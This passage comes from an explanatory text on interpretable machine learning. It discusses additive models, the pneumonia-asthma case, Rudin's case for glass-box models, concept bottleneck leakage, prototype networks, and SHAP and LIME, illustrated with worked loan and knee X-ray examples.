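4. Add together all the trees that used debts. Their sum is the curve for debts.
5. Search the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that matter jointly, rank them and keep the best few. Held-out data decide how many.
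6. Repeat the procedure on random resamples of the data and average the curves. The spread between resamples gives each curve error bars.

The program may grow many thousands of trees, but the user doesn't have to look at them, because all the trees for an input are combined into a single graph. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) apply the same idea to neural networks in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, giving each input or pair of inputs its own small network. Anyone can plot the output of a network with one input, even though nobody can interpret its weights.

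To check a prediction, the user reads the height of each curve at the applicant's values, adds the heights to the baseline and converts the total to a probability. This answers the questions of origin, reasons and sensitivity much as a scorecard does, but it takes more reading. Additive models are particularly good for checking soundness, because each graph shows an input's effect over its whole range. If the graph is a straight line, the user can check that effect completely. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Interpretability* (2017) points out that if the weight on income is positive in a linear model of repayment, no combination of other inputs can make a higher income count against a borrower. The error bars on the curves show how much each curve varies between resamples. They are easy to misread as a measure of how often the predictions come true.

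### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues recount that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

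The team also tried a less accurate program that learns readable rules. One of the rules it learned was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that relied on this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

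The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. They used logistic regression instead, where they could correct the pattern by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to 14,199 patients from the project, using 46 inputs per patient. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. In a later account, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers say they believe the old network had learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody had noticed because the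 rule learner had produced no rules about them.

The checks in the previous section would probably have missed this. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk scored higher on the test. A low predicted risk for one asthmatic patient would not have looked odd either. A tester could have resubmitted a record with asthma switched off and seen the predicted risk rise, but only if they had thought to try it, and the result would have applied only to that record. In the additive model, one graph shows whether asthma raises or lowers predicted risk, and this holds for every patient as long as asthma appears in no pairwise term.

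The graphs also showed oddities in the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, the normal range, because no patient in the dataset had a recorded value there. For 91% of patients, hospitals had entered a zero, which meant "normal" or "not measured".

An additive model is technically easy to repair. An expert can redraw a curve by hand, or delete it without shifting the overall level of risk, because each curve averages zero over the training data. Deciding where to redraw the asthma curve is harder because the data contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. Some features of the graphs also have no clear explanation. The risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because people's activity and insurance change when they retire, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently or by chance.

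*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) states that a readable model shows how a choice was made but not why its criteria were reasonable. Someone who knew nothing about asthma might have looked at the graph without questioning it.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin argues that developers should use glass-box models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with explanations attached. One reason she gives is that an attached explanation cannot match the black box on every input, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary.

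One benefit is that people can combine a readable model with facts it doesn't include. COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With the loan scorecard, an officer who learns that the late payments happened during a hospital stay can strike out those 2 points and see the risk fall to 27%. With a black box, the officer would have to guess how far to lower the 73%. (The officer's figure is a judgment too, because the bank has no track record for adjusted scores.)

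Rudin calls the commonly assumed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, and gives several examples. A model made of three rules was as accurate as COMPAS. In a 2018 contest run by FICO, organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model won one of the prizes, and readable models performed as well as the others. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved its predictions far more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

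Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that an accurate, readable model exists for a given problem. Limited data usually allow a large set of models with almost the same accuracy, called the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a readable model. This makes such a model plausible but doesn't prove that it exists, and finding it can require a lot of computation.

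Rudin therefore proposes a rule against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

The most practical objection to Rudin's argument is that a company that charges for each prediction cannot easily sell a rule that fits on a postcard. Rudin agrees and sees policy as the only solution. Readable models also take more work and skill to build. Rudin answers that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a court or hospital. That seems right for those settings, but many organisations lack analysts with the necessary skills. Another objection is that black boxes find patterns people would miss. Rudin responds that a flexible readable model might find the same patterns, but whether it does depends on the data.

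The worry about gaming is harder to dismiss. Rudin holds that people can game a score only if it was badly designed, since a credit score should improve only when creditworthiness does. But few inputs meet that standard. In Lipton's example, borrowers can raise their scores by requesting larger credit lines, without becoming more creditworthy.

### The cost in accuracy

On the pneumonia data and on a much larger set of hospital records, which Caruana and colleagues used to predict whether patients would return within 30 days, readability cost almost nothing:

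| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Boosted trees are a black-box model made of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. These trees can combine inputs freely, unlike those in an EBM, so the model can't be reduced to graphs.

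*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* provides the broadest evidence for choosing among readable models. It tested nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 datasets and seven methods for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on 79. EBMs came first on the numerical tasks, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. On yes-or-no outcomes such as loan default, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes (a simple probability model) did badly, but the other methods overlapped too much to rank reliably. Properties of the dataset, such as its size, did not help predict which method would do best. A bank would therefore have to try several methods, but it could often choose the one its staff and customers find easiest to read.

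The GOSDT algorithm produced provably minimal decision trees that were much smaller than ordinary ones and almost as accurate, but they took about 100 times as long to train.

The benchmark includes no black-box models, so it cannot show how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model. It measures readability by counting weights in linear models and nodes in trees, but does not compare readability across kinds of model, on the grounds that no objective measure covers both.

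Black-box models have also improved since Rudin wrote. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network already trained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. The user gives it the past loans, their outcomes and the new application, and it returns a prediction without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their advantage was largest when there were few loans or few defaults. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

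The newest comparison, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (October 2026), is less one-sided. Across eight medical datasets, TabPFN-3 scored higher than two boosted-tree programs on four and lower on the other four. Most gaps were tiny, but the trees led by about 0.03 on two sets of intensive-care records.

If additive models perform about as well as boosted trees, and foundation models beat boosted trees by 0.02 to 0.03 in AUC on typical small datasets, then a bank that insists on a readable model may now be giving up about that much. This is a rough guess because it combines results from different datasets. A gap of 0.03 means that, among random pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the better model correctly orders about three more pairs in every hundred. Whether that improvement justifies using an unreadable model depends on the decision.

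*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on datasets where high-order interactions, those among three or more inputs, dominate. For example, late payments might matter only for people who are both deep in debt and new to their jobs. Terms that combine two inputs can only approximate this three-way pattern.

According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), researchers still have a very limited understanding of how foundation models compute a prediction. But these models can help build readable ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose which interactions an additive model should include. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that outputs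 the curves of an additive model in one step. In both cases, the black box runs beforehand, and the user checks a prediction against the additive model's curves.

### Too many terms to follow

Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has 4,456 terms. To show that its predictions are still understandable, they list, for each of three patients, the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. One patient had a predicted risk of 92.6%, and that patient's top six terms were all drugs given during the last stay, several of them for chemotherapy. A doctor would find that list convincing.

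The six terms leave out most of the calculation, though. They add up to 1.54 on the log-odds scale, which raises the risk from the baseline rate of 8.9% to only 31%. The other 4,450 terms account for the rest of the increase to 92.6%. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms cannot fully explain a prediction, and say that fewer than 100 terms are usually relevant to any one patient. Even so, a doctor with a few minutes for each patient will not check 100 graphs. A computer can redo the sum exactly, which confirms where the prediction came from, but the doctor sees only some of the reasons for it.

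There is no agreed size at which a model stops being a glass box. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test that doesn't depend on size. Anyone who calls a model inherently explainable must divide it into parts, state what each part does and give evidence for each statement. They must then do the same for how the parts combine, until the explanation covers the whole model. The intended audience must be able to understand the statements and accept the evidence.

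Merry and colleagues applied the test to PREDICT, a formula for the risk of heart disease that about a third of general practices in New Zealand use. It has 12 inputs and three interaction terms. They explained each input (a year of age raises the risk by about 7% or 8%, for instance), then sorted the inputs into four groups that make sense to a doctor and explained how the groups add up. PREDICT passes the test, but a regression with 10,000 inputs probably does not, because although each weight is easy to explain, there may be nothing to say about how they combine except that 10,000 things add up. With a densely connected neural network, even dividing the model into meaningful parts fails. A network with only 37 units has about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections, and nothing in its structure shows which of them do something meaningful.

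The test makes people spell out a claim they usually leave to intuition, but its result depends on the audience. The explanation of PREDICT is for academics who know predictive models, and a patient might not accept it. Laub and colleagues prefer a checklist for each field. For insurance pricing, they require an exact description of every input's effect and every interaction, a ranking of the inputs by importance, and a model that leaves out unimportant ones. A regulator could enforce this checklist more easily than the test, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular customer will understand the price.

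Passing either test is no evidence that a model is sound. As Merry and colleagues write, a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong". Experiments have also tested whether people who see a readable model judge its predictions better.

### Inputs that nobody can check

Working through a glass-box model checks its arithmetic but not its inputs. Suppose the bank adds a fourth line to its scorecard, giving 2 points for a low score from an outside credit agency. The applicant can still redo the addition. But if those 2 points decide the case, the reasons for the decision lie inside the agency's model, which is a black box.

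Readers can also misinterpret inputs with plain names. In the pneumonia data, a heart rate of zero meant that the patient was probably fine. A reader who took the value literally would have wrongly thought the model's low risk estimate for such patients was absurd.

### Equally accurate models that give different reasons

Inputs often overlap, and then the data can't show which one should get the points. Suppose nearly all past borrowers with debts above 40% of income also had a credit card close to its limit. The bank could give the point for high debts or for the full card, and the two scorecards would be about equally accurate and agree for most applicants. But suppose this applicant's only debt is a car loan, and they have no credit card. The debt scorecard gives 3 points and a risk of 73%, so the bank would refuse the loan, while the card scorecard gives 2 points and a risk of 50%, so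 the bank would lend. The applicant could work through either scorecard by hand and find no mistake.

Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves for correlated inputs will also change if someone adds or removes an input and retrains the model. They therefore advise against reading the curves as showing causes. Deleting the asthma curve may also not remove the whole fault, because the curve for chronic lung disease can include part of the effect.

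In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) show how much EBMs with comparable accuracy can differ. They trained EBMs to predict demand for rental bikes from five inputs: time, temperature, wind speed, weekday, and whether it was a working day. They varied which inputs to leave out, how many pairwise terms to include, how detailed the curves could be, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. This produced 92 configurations with comparable accuracy. Some had a few coarse steps and ignored the wind or the weekday, while others had detailed, jagged curves for every input.

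Rosenberger and colleagues used this freedom to give each user a version that suited them. Rudin also sees it as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. That seems harmless for bike rentals. In the applicant's case, the letter lists the factors that actually determined the model's output, but the bank might have chosen an equally good model based on different ones. The bank can check how much this matters by training a few dozen scorecards of nearly equal accuracy and running the application through all of them. The analyst's choice of scorecard made little difference if almost all of them lead to a refusal, but it decided the case if half would lead to a loan.

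## Checking a prediction through the readable parts of a grey-box model

A scorecard is easy to check partly because its inputs already mean something to the reader. An X-ray is a grid of pixels, and a single pixel means nothing. Grey-box models for images therefore put an opaque network in front of the readable part. Three designs are common:

| Design | What a user can read | What stays hidden |
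| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept bottleneck: a network predicts named concepts, and a final step combines them | The concept values and, if it is simple, the final step | How pixels became concepts |
| Prototype network: a network compares parts of the image with stored examples | The examples, the similarity scores and their weights | Why two patches count as similar |
| Hybrid: a readable model joined to an opaque one | The readable model's share of the result | The opaque model's share |

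Engineers earlier used "grey box" to mean a physical equation with some constants estimated from data. For example, an engineer may know that a hot tank loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room, and estimate only the rate from measurements. Anyone can check the equation against a textbook and the fitted rate against common sense, since a negative rate would mean that the tank gets hotter in a cooler room. If the errors follow a pattern, such as growing on windy days, the equation leaves something out. The image models have no physical theory behind their opaque part, so users have to check it in other ways.

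### Concepts that a radiologist can correct

The standard design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). One network, *g*, turns the image *x* into a short list of named concepts, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*). A second function, *f*, computes the prediction from that list alone, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). Experts have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new ones.

Koh and colleagues tried this on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The X-ray models used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the bird models used 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 of a grade against 0.44. On the birds, they named the wrong species 20% to 24% of the time, against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

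Doctors grade arthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. Suppose that a hospital's model computes

grade = 0.5 + 1.0 × joint narrowing + 0.8 × bone spurs

where 0 means that a finding is absent, 1 that it is clearly present, and higher values that it is severe. (These weights are invented. In Koh and colleagues' knee model, *f* was itself a small neural network, which is harder to read.) For one patient, the network outputs 0.9 for narrowing and 0.7 for spurs. The sum is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.56 = 1.96, which rounds to grade 2. A radiologist looks at the same X-ray, sees no spurs and sets that value to 0. The sum falls to 1.4, so the model now predicts grade 1.

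The radiologist has checked the concepts by eye and the last step by arithmetic. The formula also shows that, with narrowing at 0.9, the grade would fall to 1 only if the spur value were below 0.125. But the radiologist has not checked how the network computed 0.7 from the pixels. The network may have scored a flaw in the image as a spur, and it could make the same error on the next patient.

The correction might also be wrong. According to *ClinNet* (2026), grade 1 requires "possible" spurs and grade 2 "definite" ones, and even experienced radiologists struggle to tell the two apart consistently. The difference matters because grade 2 is often the threshold for a diagnosis.

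Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing the network's concept values with the radiologists' labels. Correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. However, corrections made predictions slightly worse for one model, which they had trained with much more weight on the grade than on the concepts.

### From pixels to concepts

A network can predict the concepts accurately without using the relevant parts of the image. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so if most crows had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them. A network can therefore score well by recognising the species and then predicting the attributes assigned to that species.

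*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six concept models on synthetic bird pictures in which one attribute differed from what is normal for the species. Five of the six got 95% or 96% of the concepts right on ordinary photographs. On the altered pictures, each model detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, worse than chance.

Heat maps provide similar but less certain evidence. One common method placed only 26% to 40% of the evidence for a bird attribute on the right part of the bird, but another placed 53% to 68% there. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) had used such methods and drawn a harsher conclusion, that the learned concepts corresponded to nothing meaningful in the image.

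### Leakage

A concept value leaks when it contains information about something other than the named concept. For example, the training data might label bone spurs only as present or absent, but the network can output any number. It could learn to output 0.7 when the bone also looks hardened and 0.6 when it does not. The formula would then use information about hardened bone through the spur value, and a radiologist who set that value to 0 would unknowingly remove the information about both.

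Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* how easily a network's concept outputs can leak information beyond the concepts they name. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network on two concepts, "is this a 4?" and "is this a 5?" A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. The true answer to both questions was always no, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The first network's probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much the digit resembles a 4, which gives some information about which digit it is. The first network had learned its concepts before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so its training had not rewarded leakage.

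Leakage is most dangerous when the concepts leave out something important. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

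### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, *I*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, (*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ, *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*)) / *H*(*y*))

where *ĉ*ᵢ is the network's value for the concept, *c*ᵢ the true label, *y* the outcome and *H*(*y*) the total uncertainty about the outcome. The score is zero if the network's value is no more informative about the outcome than the label is. A companion score measures how much extra the concepts reveal about each other.

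Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that were both about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the task. When they replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model's task accuracy didn't drop, while the other's fell to about 70%.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. For the handwritten digits, that is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. The gap was much larger on one of Alshami and colleagues' datasets, which has only 40 concepts for telling apart 158 classes of object. A model that received the true concepts was about 12% accurate. Three models with graded concept values reached 71% to 75%, so about 60 points came from information that the concept labels don't contain. At least 98% of the concept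 values were correct, so a user would have had little reason to suspect this.

Another test, in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), scrambles the concepts so that they lose their meaning. If nothing leaks, accuracy on ten image classes should then fall to 10%, the level of chance. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but an older design called LF-CBM leaked strongly.

A low leakage score is not always good, because concepts that play no part in a prediction leak nothing into it. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a model called ECBM had the lowest score of four, 0.0017 against 0.05 to 0.11 for the others, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

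### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

The most effective remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the final step. In Alshami and colleagues' tests, this removed almost all leakage. Accuracy barely fell on the bird dataset, but it dropped to 9% or 10% on the dataset with 40 concepts. Rounding works if the list of concepts is complete enough for the task. Otherwise, the low accuracy after rounding shows how little the named concepts could predict.

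Other remedies try to keep the graded values:

- Parisini and colleagues found that training with more weight on the concepts reduces leakage, but never to zero. They advise developers to check first whether the true concepts are enough to predict the outcome. If they are not, and nobody can label more concepts, the task is unsuitable for this approach.
- *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds on the information bottleneck, a way of training a network to discard whatever a concept does not need. Alshami and colleagues tested the resulting model and found that it got only 72% of the bird concepts right, far fewer than the others.
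- *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts can influence which conclusions, so that fewer meaningless routes are open to the model.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should learn to control leakage instead of trying to remove it. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. As an example, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a hybrid on the birds with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed channels that could carry any information. Training penalized errors that the hybrid made when all the named concepts were set to their true values. The hybrid identified the species correctly 73% of the time, against 48% for a model limited to the 22 concepts, and it still responded well to corrections. It also gave weight to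 much the same concepts as the limited model. For a typical species, its five largest weights included 4.3 of the limited model's top five.

This is a good argument for the hybrid as a predictor that people can help, but a weaker one for it as a model whose predictions they can check. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that when concepts are missing, a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions either. But everything that determines a leak-free model's prediction passes through its named concepts, so a user can redo the last step in full, even if the prediction is poor. A user cannot do this when the prediction also depends on 500 unnamed channels.

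Correcting only some of a model's concepts can also make its predictions worse. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained hybrid models on bird data with 50 named concepts and the same kind of penalty. Correcting all 50 concepts improved the predictions on average. But a busy radiologist would correct only one or two, so they also corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of these orders, the average error rose above its uncorrected level at least once. Partial corrections gave the final step combinations of concepts and unnamed channels that had not occurred in training.

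Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse. The penalty cut the share of harmful sequences to 51.4% and the average worst increase in error, which was already small, by 93%, with almost no effect on accuracy. These are averages over many images, and a correction that helps on average can still make a particular prediction worse.

### Prototype networks

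A prototype network justifies its prediction by pointing to examples. ProtoPNet, the best-known one, works like this on the bird photographs:

1. During training, the network chooses ten small image patches for each of the 200 species, such as a wing bar or a patch of throat. These are the prototypes.
2. For a new photograph, it finds the region most similar to each prototype and gives the match a score.
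3. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species.
4. It predicts the species with the highest total.

A user can see the matched pairs and redo the sum. ProtoTree, a related design, arranges the prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the photograph contains a given patch.

The similarity score is the weak point. The network converts each image patch into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. Two patches can have nearly the same numbers because of their texture or lighting, even though one shows a wing and the other a branch. Such a match looks wrong to a person but may accurately reflect what the network computed.

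In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use such explanations. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, covering the two prototype networks and two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and picked the right one. The researchers removed species names and used birds that few non-experts can identify, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

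| Method (bird photographs) | Accepted when the prediction was right | Accepted when it was wrong | Picked the right one of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% |

Guessing would give 25% in the last column, which covers only images that the model had classified correctly. When the model was wrong, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps found the right species 26% of the time, and with BagNet 32%. (Kim and colleagues did not run this version for the prototype networks.)

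Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings barely correlated with the network's scores for ProtoTree (0.06), and there was no statistically significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. Participants could follow a simple decision tree, scoring 86.5% on questions about one. But when Kim and colleagues asked them to find the first step in ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with, they were no better than chance at judging whether the prediction was right.

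Participants still liked having the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task, or 11 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study's design. People are unreliable when they rate something as vague as similarity on a fine-grained scale. The study also hid the network's scores and showed the prototypes separately for each class, which is not how many of these networks reach a decision. These are fair objections to the exact percentages, and a user who saw the scores might predict the model's output better. But seeing the scores would not let the user check whether a match makes sense, because the opaque part of the model produces them.

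### Hybrids in sequence and in parallel

Some hybrids feed the output of an opaque model into a readable one. In *Greybox XAI*, Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022) train a logistic regression to recognise objects from a list of their parts. They separately train an image network to produce that list, then connect it to the regression. A user can check the combined model in the same way as a concept bottleneck. Because the two models are trained separately, the regression cannot adapt to quirks in the network's output, but the digit experiment shows that graded outputs can still carry extra information.

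Other hybrids run a readable model and an unreadable one side by side and combine their results. Examples include Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid with 500 unnamed channels and an ensemble that averages a scorecard with a neural network. Users can easily check the readable half, but it may not have determined the prediction.

### Finding out whether the opaque part decides

When a grey-box model averages a readable model with an opaque one, users can calculate how far the opaque model can move the prediction. Suppose the bank averages its scorecard with a neural network. If the scorecard gives the loan applicant a 73% risk, the average must lie between 36.5% and 86.5%. The bank's limit of 50% falls inside that range, so the decision depends on the network, and the applicant gets the loan only if the network's risk is 27% or less. For an applicant with a scorecard risk of 5%, the network would have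 to output more than 95% to cause a refusal, so the scorecard almost determines the decision. If the bank reveals the final figure and how it weights the two models, the applicant can also subtract the scorecard's contribution to find the network's.

For a model with unnamed channels, the developer can remove one part and see how the predictions change. When the developers of *Knee-xRAI* (2026), a system for grading knees, withdrew the evidence on joint narrowing, the share of grade 4 knees it recognised fell from 88% to 0%. Withdrawing the evidence on hardened bone changed almost nothing. This is reassuring, because doctors define the higher grades mainly by narrowing. It is a warning sign if a model is just as accurate without the concepts it is supposed to use. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment on concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a long list of numbers.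 Training them with up to 90% of the bird concepts removed left their accuracy essentially unchanged, so most of the named concepts can't have been necessary.

These tests describe the model in general, so checking a single patient's prediction requires a separate test. Suppose the knee model also had unnamed channels that added 0.3 to this patient's score. After the radiologist's correction, the total would be 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7, and the grade would stay at 2 although the named findings alone would give 1. To detect this, someone can set the unnamed channels to their average over other patients and see whether the grade changes. The result is only a guide, since the substitution may create a combination of values that was not in the training data.

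A pure concept bottleneck has no unnamed channels, but an opaque network still supplies the concept values. The radiologist can instead enter a value for every concept without looking at the network's. If the grade stays the same, the radiologist's findings and the formula are enough to produce it. For the example patient, the radiologist would enter 0 for spurs and 1 for narrowing, which gives 1.5 and rounds up to grade 2. With the network's 0.9 for narrowing, the total was 1.4, or grade 1. No radiologist can see the difference between 0.9 and 1.0 on an X-ray, so once spurs are set to 0, the opaque network's value for narrowing determines whether this patient has grade 1 or grade 2.

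## Explanations computed after the fact and how to test them

Many models have no readable steps, so their users get a post hoc explanation, which a separate program computes after training. Rudin objects to such explanations because they cannot match the black box on every input, but they can still answer a narrower question correctly. Users therefore need to know which question each method answers.

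*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with these methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the prediction. Together they named 16 techniques for computing it.

A second invented loan model, small enough to check by hand, shows how the main methods differ. It uses two yes-or-no facts, and the bank again refuses anyone whose risk is above 50%.

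| Late payments | High debts | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 70% |

The applicant has both late payments and high debts, so the risk is 70%.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. SHAP, the best-known software for computing them, treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings:

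1. Choose a reference case. Here it is someone with neither late payments nor high debts, whose risk is 10%.
2. Change the reference's inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how much the risk rises at each step.
3. Do this for every possible order of the inputs and average the results.

| Order | Late payments add | High debts add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments first | 10 points | 50 points |
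| High debts first | 50 points | 10 points |
| Average | 30 points | 30 points |

For *d* inputs, the formula is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*.

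Each factor receives 30 points, and together they account for the 60-point difference between the reference and the applicant. This attribution is correct, but without the high debts the applicant's risk would fall by 50 points, from 70% to 20%, not by 30 as most readers would infer. The 30 is the average of the 50 points that high debts add for people with late payments, like this applicant, and the 10 points they add for everyone else.

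An attribution can also overstate the effect of removing a factor. Suppose the risk were 10% with neither factor and 70% with either one or both. Each factor would again receive 30 points, but removing the debts would leave the risk at 70%. The same attribution therefore fits both a model in which removing the debts reverses the refusal and one in which it has no effect.

The numbers also depend on the reference. If the bank compares the applicant with someone who has high debts but no late payments, the late payments receive 50 points and the debts receive none. SHAP usually averages over a sample of past cases, called the background. It can fill in the inputs outside *S* in two ways. The marginal version copies them from background cases, which can produce impossible records, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The conditional version uses only values that are plausible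 given the applicant's other facts. The two agree in general only if the inputs are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The conditional version can also give credit to an input that the model ignores if that input correlates with one the model uses.

Computing Shapley values exactly for a model with d inputs requires the model's output for 2ᵈ sets of inputs, so most programs use a sample of those sets. KernelSHAP samples sets at random and uses a weighted regression to estimate all the values at once. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 1,500 sampled sets and 40 background cases for a model with 12 inputs, and each explanation took about 2.5 seconds. TreeSHAP is faster for models built from decision trees, but it needs access to the trees.

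### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case:

1. Create many altered copies of the case.
2. Get the black box's output for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, usually with only a few inputs.
5. Report the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

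For images, the altered copies have whole patches blanked out.

The loan model allows only four records, so the fit is easy to work out. The result depends on how quickly the weights shrink:

| Weight multiplied by, for each changed fact | Coefficient for each factor |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (all records count equally) | 30 points |
| 0.5 | 37 points |
| 0.1 | 46 points |

The coefficient approaches 50, the true effect of removing one factor, as the neighbourhood narrows. With a wide neighbourhood it is 30, the same as the SHAP value. All three are correct answers to slightly different questions, and whoever sets up the software chooses the question, often by keeping the default setting.

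A LIME coefficient describes the best-fitting straight line, which may fit badly. With a factor of 0.5, the line predicts a risk of 66% for the applicant and 29% without the debts, while the model gives 70% and 20%. In Patel's study, the linear models typically reproduced only about 55% of the variation in the black box's nearby outputs. Software can report this percentage beside each explanation, and a bank should ignore the coefficients when it is low.

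### Gradient heat maps

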